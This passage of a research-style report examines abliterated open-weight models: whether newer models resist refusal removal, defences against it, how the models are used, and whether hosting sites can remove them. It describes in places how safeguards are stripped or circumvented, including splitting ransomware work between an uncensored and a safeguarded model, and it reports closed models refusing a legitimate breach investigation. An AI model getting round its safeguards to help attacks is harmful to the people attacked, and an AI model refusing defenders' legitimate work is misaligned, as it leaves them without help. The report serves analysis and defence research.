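
The method used to get past a model's refusals can make its answers worse. Young cites a study in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless subjects and then used jailbreaks to get answers. Because the subjects were harmless, they could check the answers for accuracy. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%. These jailbreaks were prompts rather than edits to the weights, so the figure does not apply to uncensored models. But researchers could test those models in the same way, by training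 a model to refuse mathematics problems, abliterating it, and checking whether it solved them as well as before.

A weak uncensored model may also be useful in combination with a stronger one. Sokhansanj cites a team that used an uncensored model to produce basic ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The team needed the uncensored model only for the part that the more capable model would have refused.

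## Are newer models harder to uncensor?

Some newer models keep far more of their refusals after abliteration than their predecessors did, but others keep no more. The most direct evidence comes from Young, who compared five older models with their successors and found that whether the newer one was harder to uncensor depended on the model and the method. Developers can also train a model to resist removal before they release it. Several such defences did well in their inventors' tests, though some fail against methods they were not built to stop. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has held up better, but it works only for specialised knowledge.

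### The claim that abliteration is failing

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, made this claim when he introduced Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a method that adjusts weights without identifying a refusal direction. He wrote that standard abliteration usually works on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation.

He posted this in a discussion of Heretic's code, and his evidence there, including better results on gpt-oss-20b, had no outside review. He was also presenting ARA as the solution, and it has since become Heretic's default method. As far as Young knows, nobody had tested the claim independently before his study.

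### Five pairs of models

In each of Young's pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. He edited every model with at least three direction-based methods and with ARA, then gave the edited models the same 972 harmful requests. He used WildGuard, a language model, to judge which responses were refusals. Removal counted as harder if, after editing, the newer model refused more often than the older one.

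The table shows the change in the refusal rate from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points. A plus sign means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits, on average | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
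| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. Both originals refused about 84% of the requests. After one kind of direction-based edit, the older model refused 3.6% and the newer one 65.0%, while ARA worked about equally well on both. As a possible reason, Young mentions a study of a small OLMo model in which training on refusals with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove with a single direction. He did not test whether this explains his own result.

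The larger Qwen pair showed the opposite, since ARA lost more of its effect on the newer model than the older methods did. The newer Qwen model also refused 13.1 points more than the older one before editing, so the gap that remained after direction-based editing may only mean that there was more refusal to remove. With Mistral, a similar initial gap disappeared after editing. The small Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model refused 6.8 points less than the older one after direct editing.

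These averages also understate what a producer can do, because a producer needs only one method that works. In Young's best result for each newer model, the refusal rate fell to 0.6% for Gemma-4-31B, 4.0% for Mistral-Small-3.2, 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B, 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and 18.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. Someone else had already published a version of Olmo-3.1-32B with a refusal rate of 0.7%, even though that model showed the largest increase in resistance to direction-based editing over its predecessor.

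### How far to trust the comparison

Young gave each method 100 attempts per model and accepted only edits that, by Heretic's quick measure, changed the model's answers to harmless requests very little. For a direction-based method on one of the larger models, the search took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. A determined producer can search for much longer or accept a bigger change, so the refusals left in Young's models are an upper limit on what such a producer would leave.

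Young also ran each search on the larger models only once, although the search is partly random. When he repeated the searches on the smallest pair, all ten refusal rates changed, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after ARA disappeared in the second run. He estimated in two ways how much such variation could affect the other pairs. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based editing was too large to attribute to chance under both estimates.

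That result was measured with WildGuard, whose ratings nobody has checked against those of human readers on edited models. The Allen Institute made both WildGuard and OLMo, and it used about 50,000 requests from WildGuard's dataset to train the OLMo models, which could have affected how WildGuard rated their answers. The finding does not depend on WildGuard alone, however, because using Qwen3Guard as a second judge gave a similar increase of 32.3 points.

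Even if newer models really are harder to uncensor, better safety training may not be the reason, because they also differ from the older models in size and architecture. For example, the rescaling described earlier could weaken an edit more on one model than on another. When Young corrected for rescaling in one type of edit, the gap between the two OLMo models shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. He did not correct for it in the other direction-based edits, so rescaling may still explain part of those results.

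### Training a model to withstand abliteration

In the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". They cited studies in which further training on fewer than 100 examples restored knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. Researchers have also published defences specifically against abliteration, some before that update and some since.

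One defence against abliteration, which Young cites, spreads refusal over more of the model's answer. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Yu and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction while training Llama-3-8B, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. This lowered abliteration's success rate from 53% to 10%.

Other defences mislead the person editing the model. Muhamed and colleagues added a strong decoy signal to Llama-3-8B so that an editing program would remove it and leave the real refusals intact. This cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. Russinovich's defence lets the producer remove the refusals, but the model then gives false answers to most hazardous requests. A user without the expertise to check them might not notice.

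Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to make the refusal direction hard to find. Their method trains the model so that its activity along that direction looks alike for harmful and harmless requests. It measures the gap between the two groups by squaring the difference between their averages and dividing by the sum of their variances (how spread out each group is).

Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the refusal direction, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a variance of 4. The separation is 8² ÷ (4 + 4), or 8. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 1² ÷ 8, or 0.125. Shrinking all the model's numbers wouldn't lower the separation, since halving them divides both the squared difference and the variances by four. The training also rewards the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before,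 so its refusals have to depend on something other than the difference in averages.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They used four abliteration attacks. According to their survey, earlier researchers had tested each defence against at most one. They also checked whether the models still gave coherent and direct answers. Without that check, a defence that reduces a model to gibberish can look successful, because an automatic judge will score gibberish as harmless.

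INSEP had the best average score, which combined resistance with the quality of the answers. But its inventors ran the contest, and they did not test any of the defences against further training on harmful examples, which a producer could try after failing to abliterate a protected model. Young adds that defences built around the refusal direction may lose value as producers adopt methods such as ARA that don't need to find such a direction.

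### Training meant to survive tampering

An older group of defences, by contrast, was designed to resist retraining but not direct editing of the model's weights.

During training, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly simulates retraining the model on harmful examples, checks whether the result would still refuse, and adjusts the original weights to make refusal more likely. Another defence, SEAM, tries to make harmful retraining ruin the model. Each task has a direction of weight change that improves the model fastest. SEAM trains the model so that these directions for harmful and ordinary answers point more nearly opposite ways. Each step towards better harmful answers should then make the model worse at everything else.

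Such defences had a poor record even against the retraining they were built to resist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier tests and concluded that at most several hundred training steps (small updates to the weights) could consistently undo these defences. They left TAR out of their own experiments partly because other researchers had found that it made models less fluent.

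In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both defences against abliteration. They applied the defences to copies of Llama-3.1-8B, then edited the copies without retraining. The table shows how often the edited models gave harmful answers to requests from three standard collections.

| Requests | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
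| BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 33% |

SEAM made little difference. TAR helped more, but its figures are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues report 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench in what appears to be the same test. Young summarises their results as success rates of 79% to 98% on defended models, against 99% without a defence. That range roughly fits the SEAM results but is too high for TAR.

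All these rates also overstate how often a single uncensored model would give harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a success if any of them gave a harmful answer, but a producer normally publishes one version. When the researchers picked a single version in advance, using separate requests, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails requests, 84% of the AdvBench ones and only 8% of the HarmBench ones. The HarmBench result was probably due to an unlucky pick, because the rate rose to 90% with five versions. The corresponding single-version rates for TAR were 6%, 30% and 40%.

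Kuo and colleagues designed an extra training stage that includes abliteration among the attacks the model has to withstand. Adding this stage to the existing defences lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%. They believe any safeguard that leaves harmful knowledge in the model will remain vulnerable to simple attacks, because the attacker only has to bring that knowledge out.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

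Because removing refusals cannot add missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving material out of the training data would protect a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

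The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On that test the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

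The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences that developers add after pretraining. One such defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

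O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 training steps as many. Anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But only one producer would have to pay for it, and could then publish the retrained model for everyone else.

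Abliteration targets trained refusal and needs no correct answers, because the model already contains them, whereas restoring missing knowledge means finding the answers and training the model on them.

A user can also give a model the missing information directly, without retraining it. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions based on research abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering largely prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together.

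The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so the result shows only that the models could find a fact in a passage. It doesn't show that they could guide someone through laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for such documents could read them without a model. A more capable model might still help by explaining and combining many of them.

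Filtering may not work as well on the leading open-weight models. The test models were small, had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other public models of their size. By August 2025, some large developers had said they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Filtering also does little about harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing insults or scam emails. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but can also help hackers, so a developer who filtered it out would lose much of the model's value.

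## What are uncensored models used for?

People use uncensored models for ordinary chat, sexual role-play, fiction, security work and some crime, but nobody knows in what proportions. Researchers have found hundreds of applications that run on these models, but only a few cases in which someone apparently used one to plan or commit a crime.

Nobody knows how common each use is, because people often run these models on their own computers, where others can't see the conversations. WXXI News could therefore offer little more than anecdotes about how people use abliterated models. Researchers have instead studied public material, such as application code, websites, model descriptions and forum posts. Each source overstates some uses and misses others.

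### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs did the largest study of applications. It searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models and for words and topic labels common in projects that use them, which produced 44,705 candidate repositories. A language model classified these, leaving 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, made one the default or recommended one to the user.

About 37% of these applications, or roughly 600, are general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each make up 16%. The rest include coding tools and 92 applications for sexual or other adult role-play and storytelling.

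10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were intended for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that requires a model that doesn't refuse. One GitHub user, for example, maintains both a hacking assistant and a malware generator built on a Dolphin model. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program for writing ghost stories would presumably have counted as ambiguous.

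At least 145 of the 411 malicious applications were not hacking tools, since the study found only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if every adult role-play and storytelling application were among these 145, at least 53 would remain, and some of those were probably chatbots. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, so the 25% figure could be much too high or much too low.

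A repository shows that somebody wrote a program and how they described it, but not whether anyone runs it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, and those for adult role-play and storytelling averaged 3.7. Most are probably personal projects with few users. Stars can understate an application's reach, though, because people may use it without visiting GitHub. About 110 of the repositories mention Telegram, a messaging service where a bot can offer a model to people who would not know how to install one.

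Like a download count, the code also doesn't show what users intend, and the largest category, general chatbots, could serve almost any purpose.

10a Labs treats the use of an uncensored model as a deliberate choice by the application's developer. That is surely true of a malware generator, but 10a Labs' findings suggest that convenience also matters. Dolphin models run 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Ollama offering them by default. Someone who wanted a free model to summarise documents might have picked Dolphin without caring much about refusals.

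The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic was released, so easier abliteration did not start it. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama, although developers were presumably building more AI applications of every kind then.

Public code is also a poor place to look for serious criminals, who have good reason to keep their tools private. Non-English projects are probably undercounted, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search.

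An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported a very different figure for malicious applications. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, and two security professionals spent seven days reviewing the resulting 1,045 repositories. They identified 229 applications that used such models and classed 14 of them, or 6%, as malicious. Eleven of the 14 were for adult role-play and three were for storytelling. Most of the other applications were harmless local tools, such as voice assistants and document processors.

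Several differences could explain why one study found 25% and the other 6%. 10a Labs also searched for words associated with particular kinds of application, which may have turned up more hacking tools. Its search ran about eight months later. Lin and colleagues counted some base models as uncensored, which ordinary applications may well use. Judging intent from a project's description is also partly subjective. The share of malicious applications therefore depends heavily on how researchers search and what they call malicious, and 25% is not a good estimate of the share of users with bad intentions.

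### Websites, model descriptions and criminal forums

Lin and colleagues also studied websites that offer uncensored chat. They collected 853 sites from seven directories of AI applications and narrowed these to 188 that appeared to generate uncensored text. To find out which models the sites used, they checked settings pages, read users' discussions and monitored the traffic between the sites and a browser. They identified models for 65 sites, 52 of which used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

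Of the 52 sites, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered adult storytelling. Some offered more than one. The study describes 43 of the sites as providing malicious services, but most of these offered role-play or storytelling. Sexual fiction between a consenting adult and a chatbot is legal in many countries, so "malicious" here does not necessarily mean criminal. The researchers included every site listed in two directories of sexual chatbots, which inflates that category.

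Some sexual role-play involves abuse. Lin and colleagues examined Muah.AI, a role-play service with over 14,000 active users, and learned from users' discussions that two of its models were renamed versions of Dolphin. They cite a 404 Media report that hacked data from the service contained requests describing child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such material and had begun to remove it, but users found ways to disguise it. The hacked data is some of the best evidence of harmful use because it contains people's actual requests, but it doesn't show which model answered them, since paying customers could also choose GPT-4 and other models.

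The descriptions of uncensored models on Hugging Face also suggest what people want from the models. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of their 11,598 models for words related to ten kinds of use. They checked 100 models by hand and found that the method was right for 93. The table compares the results with the two sets of applications. The last two columns can each add up to more than 100% because a site or model may have several purposes.

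| Use | GitHub applications (10a Labs) | Websites (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*) | Model descriptions (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General uncensored chat or content | 37% | 29% | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 5% | 71% | 30% |
| Adult storytelling | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Hacking, security or malicious code | 16%, including tools that may be defensive | 19% | 4%, offensive security only |

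Role-play accounts for most of the websites but very little of the public code. People who want a fictional companion may prefer a finished service, while programmers who enjoy building security tools often publish them. The columns describe different groups of people, so averaging them would not give a better estimate.

Compressed copies also distort the last column, because they make up most of the models. A role-play model that redistributors copied 20 times counts 21 times. Producers also write the descriptions to attract users, so the descriptions show who they hope will download a model, not who does. For example, Stokel-Walker found an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose makers say it is "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it by writing working ransomware.

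Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant posts, which mentioned 61 models. About 20 of the posts advertised applications, including WormGPT, whose seller said it ran on GPT-J-6B. GPT-J-6B is a base model, so nobody needed to remove refusals from it. In the other posts, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to these applications.

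Thirty-two is a small number, but it is a minimum because the search would have missed sellers who did not name their model or who renamed it, a common practice that Muah.AI also followed. The posts also come from sellers and hobbyists whose claims the researchers could not fully check. An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined 212 criminal AI services and found that some used jailbreak prompts on ordinary models instead of using uncensored ones.

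### Individual cases

Few public cases involve extremists or criminals, and the evidence in them varies in strength. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that in January 2026, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room posted what they said was a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI about how much explosive it would take to destroy a building in the United States. The person claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. The organisation's researchers asked the free version for such instructions and did not get any.

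This is weak evidence about uncensored models. The conversation may not be genuine, nobody has connected it to an actual plot, and a service can call itself Uncensored AI without using a model modified to remove refusals. The researchers' test is also inconclusive because they did not try the paid version.

A better documented case is a chatbot that a self-described Nazi made from a model without safeguards and sold for $14.88, a number with significance for neo-Nazis. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. Tech Against Terrorism, the counter-extremism organisation that found it, could confirm that it existed and what it would answer. It is unknown how many people bought it or what they did with it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that, apart from this chatbot, the organisation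 found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested.

Evidence that people use these models for fraud and hacking is just as limited. According to WXXI News, the security company Alice found a cybercrime forum exchange in which one user asked how to get past an AI model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. The exchange shows that people in criminal circles know about the program, but not that either user ran a scam with it.

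Attackers have used AI, but most known cases don't involve a confirmed uncensored model. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools. A soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also used a chat program, which officials did not name.

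Investigators may be more likely to learn about the use of ordinary chatbots, because those leave records on a company's servers. Someone who deletes a local model and its conversations may leave little to find. The lack of confirmed attacks involving uncensored models is some evidence that they have not yet played a large part in terrorism, but it does not rule out occasional use.

People with bad intentions may also not need an uncensored model, because an ordinary one may help them if they lie about their purpose. In its second set of tests, Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the models gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Users who claimed to be safety researchers got a usable answer to 16.9% of requests, compared with just under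 2% for users who said they were terrorists.

Uncensored models help with harmful requests far more consistently than the original models do. All 13 abliterated models tested for safety failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 after abliteration, on a scale where 100 is best, according to CBS News. The tests measured whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether anyone could carry out an attack with its help, and a model with 8 billion weights makes many mistakes.

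### Legitimate uses

Security professionals have the most obvious need for uncensored models. They write the same kinds of phishing emails and attack code that criminals do, both to test a company's defences and to train its employees to recognise phishing. SC Media reports that some security firms find uncensored models useful for advanced tests, while others prefer to train existing models for the job.

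Refusals can also hinder defenders during a real attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but they misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that its staff turned to Chinese open-weight models. He did not say that these models were uncensored, and ordinary open-weight models may have been enough.

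The same uncensored model can be used for both authorized security testing and real attacks. Lin and colleagues describe a company that markets its uncensored model as a cybersecurity assistant. The company's home page offered examples of requests for attack code, and members of underground forums discussed the model. The code for a simulated attack may be identical to the code for a real one, so the model cannot determine whether the user has permission to attack the target.

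Police and counterterrorism researchers can use uncensored models to simulate how an attacker might plan. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, gave this example to WXXI News, although he worries about the models. Safety researchers also need them. Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 to learn what other people could do with it, and anyone who develops a defence against abliteration has to test it by trying to remove the model's refusals.

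Fiction is probably a much more common use than any of these, judging by the number of models and websites for role-play and storytelling. A novelist may want a convincing murderer or an explicit love scene, and a model that stops to object is not much help. Other people just want answers to harmless questions that ordinary models wrongly refuse. Lin and colleagues found 390 models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which refusal training can make models too cautious. The study lists medical advice among "malicious functionalities", a label broad enough to include legitimate uses. An uncensored model can still give bad medical advice, though, and it may be less likely to tell the user to see a doctor.

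Nobody has measured how often people use uncensored models for any of these purposes. Both legitimate and harmful uses exist, but neither supporters nor critics can show which is more common.

### Should these models exist?

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, compares AI models to search engines. He considers them tools for finding and processing information, so he thinks criminals will use them along with everyone else. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine".

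His larger concern is power. He objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and he expects governments and large companies to have unrestricted models whatever rules apply to the public. He told WXXI News that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful can use such models. Someone could accept that uncensored models help some criminals and still agree with him, because they think concentrating control over AI would be worse.

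The comparison with a search engine works best for facts that are already easy to find, and less well when a model adapts information to the user's situation, answers follow-up questions and fixes mistakes. Hunter worries most about how a model talks to its user. He described abliterated models that responded to plans for violence with cheerful approval, and fears that an isolated person could take this as encouragement. CBS News reported that in one of Tech Against Terrorism's tests, a user who claimed to be a terrorist asked how to radicalise someone, and an abliterated Llama model began its answer with "A candid confession!" Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, has a similar fear about vulnerable teenagers.

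The cheerful tone probably comes from the original developer. Companies train assistants to be friendly and supportive, and abliteration leaves most of that training intact. An abliterated model can therefore answer a question about bombs as enthusiastically as a harmless one. This makes Hunter's concern plausible, but no public case shows that an abliterated model led someone to violence. The same concern applies to ordinary chatbots, which some parents have accused of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

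Critics also disagree with Weidmann about making such models freely available. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter. A professional security team could usually make its own uncensored model too. Ready-made copies matter most to people without the skill or patience to make their own, including novelists and hobbyists as well as would-be fraudsters.

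Tech Against Terrorism calls abliteration "a proliferation problem" and wants companies to restrict access to altered models that fail an independent test, according to The National. It does not want to end the release of open-weight models. Jernite replied that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research and that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Hugging Face hosts these models and Tech Against Terrorism promotes its own tests for judging them.

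Hadley and Jernite disagree partly about what to do when nobody can observe how people use a model. Hadley's organisation judges a model by what it will do when asked, because waiting for evidence of attacks could mean waiting until people have died. Jernite objects that the fact that a model will answer is weak evidence of harm when many of the people asking have good reasons. Better data on use would narrow this dispute, but many users choose local models for their privacy, which also prevents anyone from collecting that data.

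Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, has not taken either side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker.

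## Can hubs, licences or laws keep them out of circulation?

Hubs, licences and laws have not kept uncensored models out of circulation so far. A hub can delete a model, but other accounts have often copied it by then, and Hugging Face leaves most uncensored models up. Many licences let people remove a model's refusals, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the main bills in the US Congress are aimed at people who do so. Deleting uncensored models could still make them harder to find, which would mostly affect people who could not make their own.

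### What deleting a model leaves behind

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original uncensored model on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted an original, the full-size weights and the producer's description would disappear from the site, and programs that fetch the model from that address would stop working. The compressed copies would stay, because each one is a separate file in another account's repository. Any merges built from the model, versions on Ollama and copies people had saved would also remain.

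If a hub removed only the full-size file of an uncensored model, most people with ordinary computers would hardly notice, because they use compressed copies. Producers who build on the model would lose more, because further training and merging work best with full-size weights. But somebody may have saved the file and could upload it again, and anyone with the right software can repeat the edit on the official model.

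In the most extreme case, other accounts have made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals, which is 22% of all the copies 10a Labs found. Closing that producer's account would remove the 192 original repositories but not the copies.

Many other originals may have no copies, though 10a Labs does not give a number. The largest redistributor converts models on request, so a model that nobody requests may exist only in its producer's account. Deleting the producer's repository could then remove the model from public view, so deletion works best on the models that the fewest people want.

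### Would it help to target the redistributors?

Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest made 2,905, Triangle104 made 936, and the third made 364. The third account's owner claims to belong to the largest account's team, so one team may have made 40% of the copies.

10a Labs concludes that deleting producers' models does little to reduce supply, and that acting against a few redistributors would do more. Without the three largest accounts, there would have been 3,959 compressed copies, or about 1.1 per original instead of 2.4. It is unclear how many models would then have had no compressed copy, because redistributors often convert the same ones. For example, Triangle104 and the largest redistributor both made copies of the Venice edition of Mistral Small, so deleting either account would have left the other's copies available.

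Other people could also take over the work. Compressing a model takes only free software and no knowledge of how refusals work, and about 1,000 other accounts on Hugging Face already do it, averaging four copies each. They have little reason to do more while one team handles everybody's requests, but some would probably expand if that team disappeared. The concentration of copies in a few accounts shows that those accounts are convenient, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could replace them.

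Closing a redistributor's account can also remove many ordinary models. The account with 364 uncensored copies holds more than 26,000 models, so about 1.4% of them are uncensored. Hugging Face could instead delete just those 364, but it would first have to identify them.

Targeting the accounts that redistribute these models would probably reduce downloads for a while. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of downloads. Replacement accounts would start with no followers and no request system, and some casual users would give up before finding them. Hugging Face would have to keep removing new copies to make the effect last. Checking for identical files would not find them all, because compressing the same model differently produces a different file.

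### The disappearance of Triangle104

The Triangle104 account is a partial test of these arguments. It chose models to convert by looking for words associated with removing refusals, and its 936 copies made up 11% of the total. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data.

10a Labs cites this as evidence that removal fails, writing that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but it does not report how many survive or where. The files in the account are gone, so any surviving copies must be on people's computers or in other accounts. Triangle104 had mostly converted other people's models, so the originals were probably unaffected, and another redistributor could convert them again.

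10a Labs could use its existing list to find out how much the disappearance of the second-largest redistributor mattered. It would need to check, for each of the 936 copies, whether the original is still online and whether another account offers a compressed version. If most of the models have another compressed version, the disappearance made little difference. If most have none, the disappearance removed up to 11% of the ready-to-run supply at once, which would support targeting redistributors.

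It is also unclear whether Hugging Face closed the account for breaking a rule or the owner deleted it, so the case cannot show how Hugging Face treats redistributors.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content by its intended purpose. It bans content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to an extract in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, published by ConductAtlas, an archive of online platforms' terms. Uncensored models can write malicious code on request, but so can many ordinary models. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks.

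Another clause could cover far more models. It requires users, before uploading anything, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate pro-terror material or material that sexually exploits children. ConductAtlas labels this in one place as a duty of Australian users and in another as a duty of users generally. Removing a model's refusals increases both risks, so a strict reading would rule out most uncensored models. Thousands are still on the site, so Hugging Face apparently does not read the clause that way.

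Hugging Face could also act without relying on either clause. ConductAtlas describes a provision that lets the company moderate material outside the listed categories as machine learning develops, but defines no criteria or procedure for doing so. The company can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend accounts. It therefore has the power to remove uncensored models and has chosen to leave most of them up.

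That choice fits the approach Hugging Face described in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). The company wanted users and repository owners to resolve disputes together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". The announcement focused on consent, such as whether people had agreed to the use of their image, and did not mention models that don't refuse requests.

Hugging Face has also struggled to enforce clearer rules. Its policy bans sexual images of people who have not consented, but the non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the hosted applications it audited checked their output. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine leading image-editing applications undressed a woman in a test picture. It is much easier to see that such a picture breaks the rules than to decide whether a general-purpose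 language model is "designed" for hacking.

### One model removed, similar ones left up

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that its producer had advertised for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same producer still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, along with an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the remaining GLM-5.3. The producer claimed this model refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

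The policy depends on what a model is designed for, so the producer's advertising might explain why only one of the two GLM-5.3 versions disappeared. But other accounts were still offering models explicitly for attacks, including versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 and the GLM-5.3 version described earlier, whose makers claimed to have used it to write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Perhaps people had reported only the one it removed.

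If removal depends on whether a model is advertised for hacking, producers can avoid it by changing the model's name and description. The weights would be just as capable of helping with an attack. A rule against such advertising could still help by making the models harder to find for someone searching for a hacking tool.

### What has changed since Nvidia's offer

On 2 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*.

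The agreement has had no visible effect on the rules for uncensored models. The content policy is still dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change when it last captured the page on 21 October, seven weeks after the deal. Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version during those weeks, but no public evidence links the removal to Nvidia.

Nvidia has promised to keep the site open in line with Hugging Face's existing practices, and to let people upload and download the models they choose. That makes a general ban on uncensored models less likely, but individual models could still be removed, as already happens on Hugging Face.

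Both companies have also opposed broad limits on open-weight models. In July they signed a letter with Microsoft, Meta and others that acknowledged the risks but called for targeted safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. The companies could restrict models advertised for crime without contradicting that position, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

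### Licences

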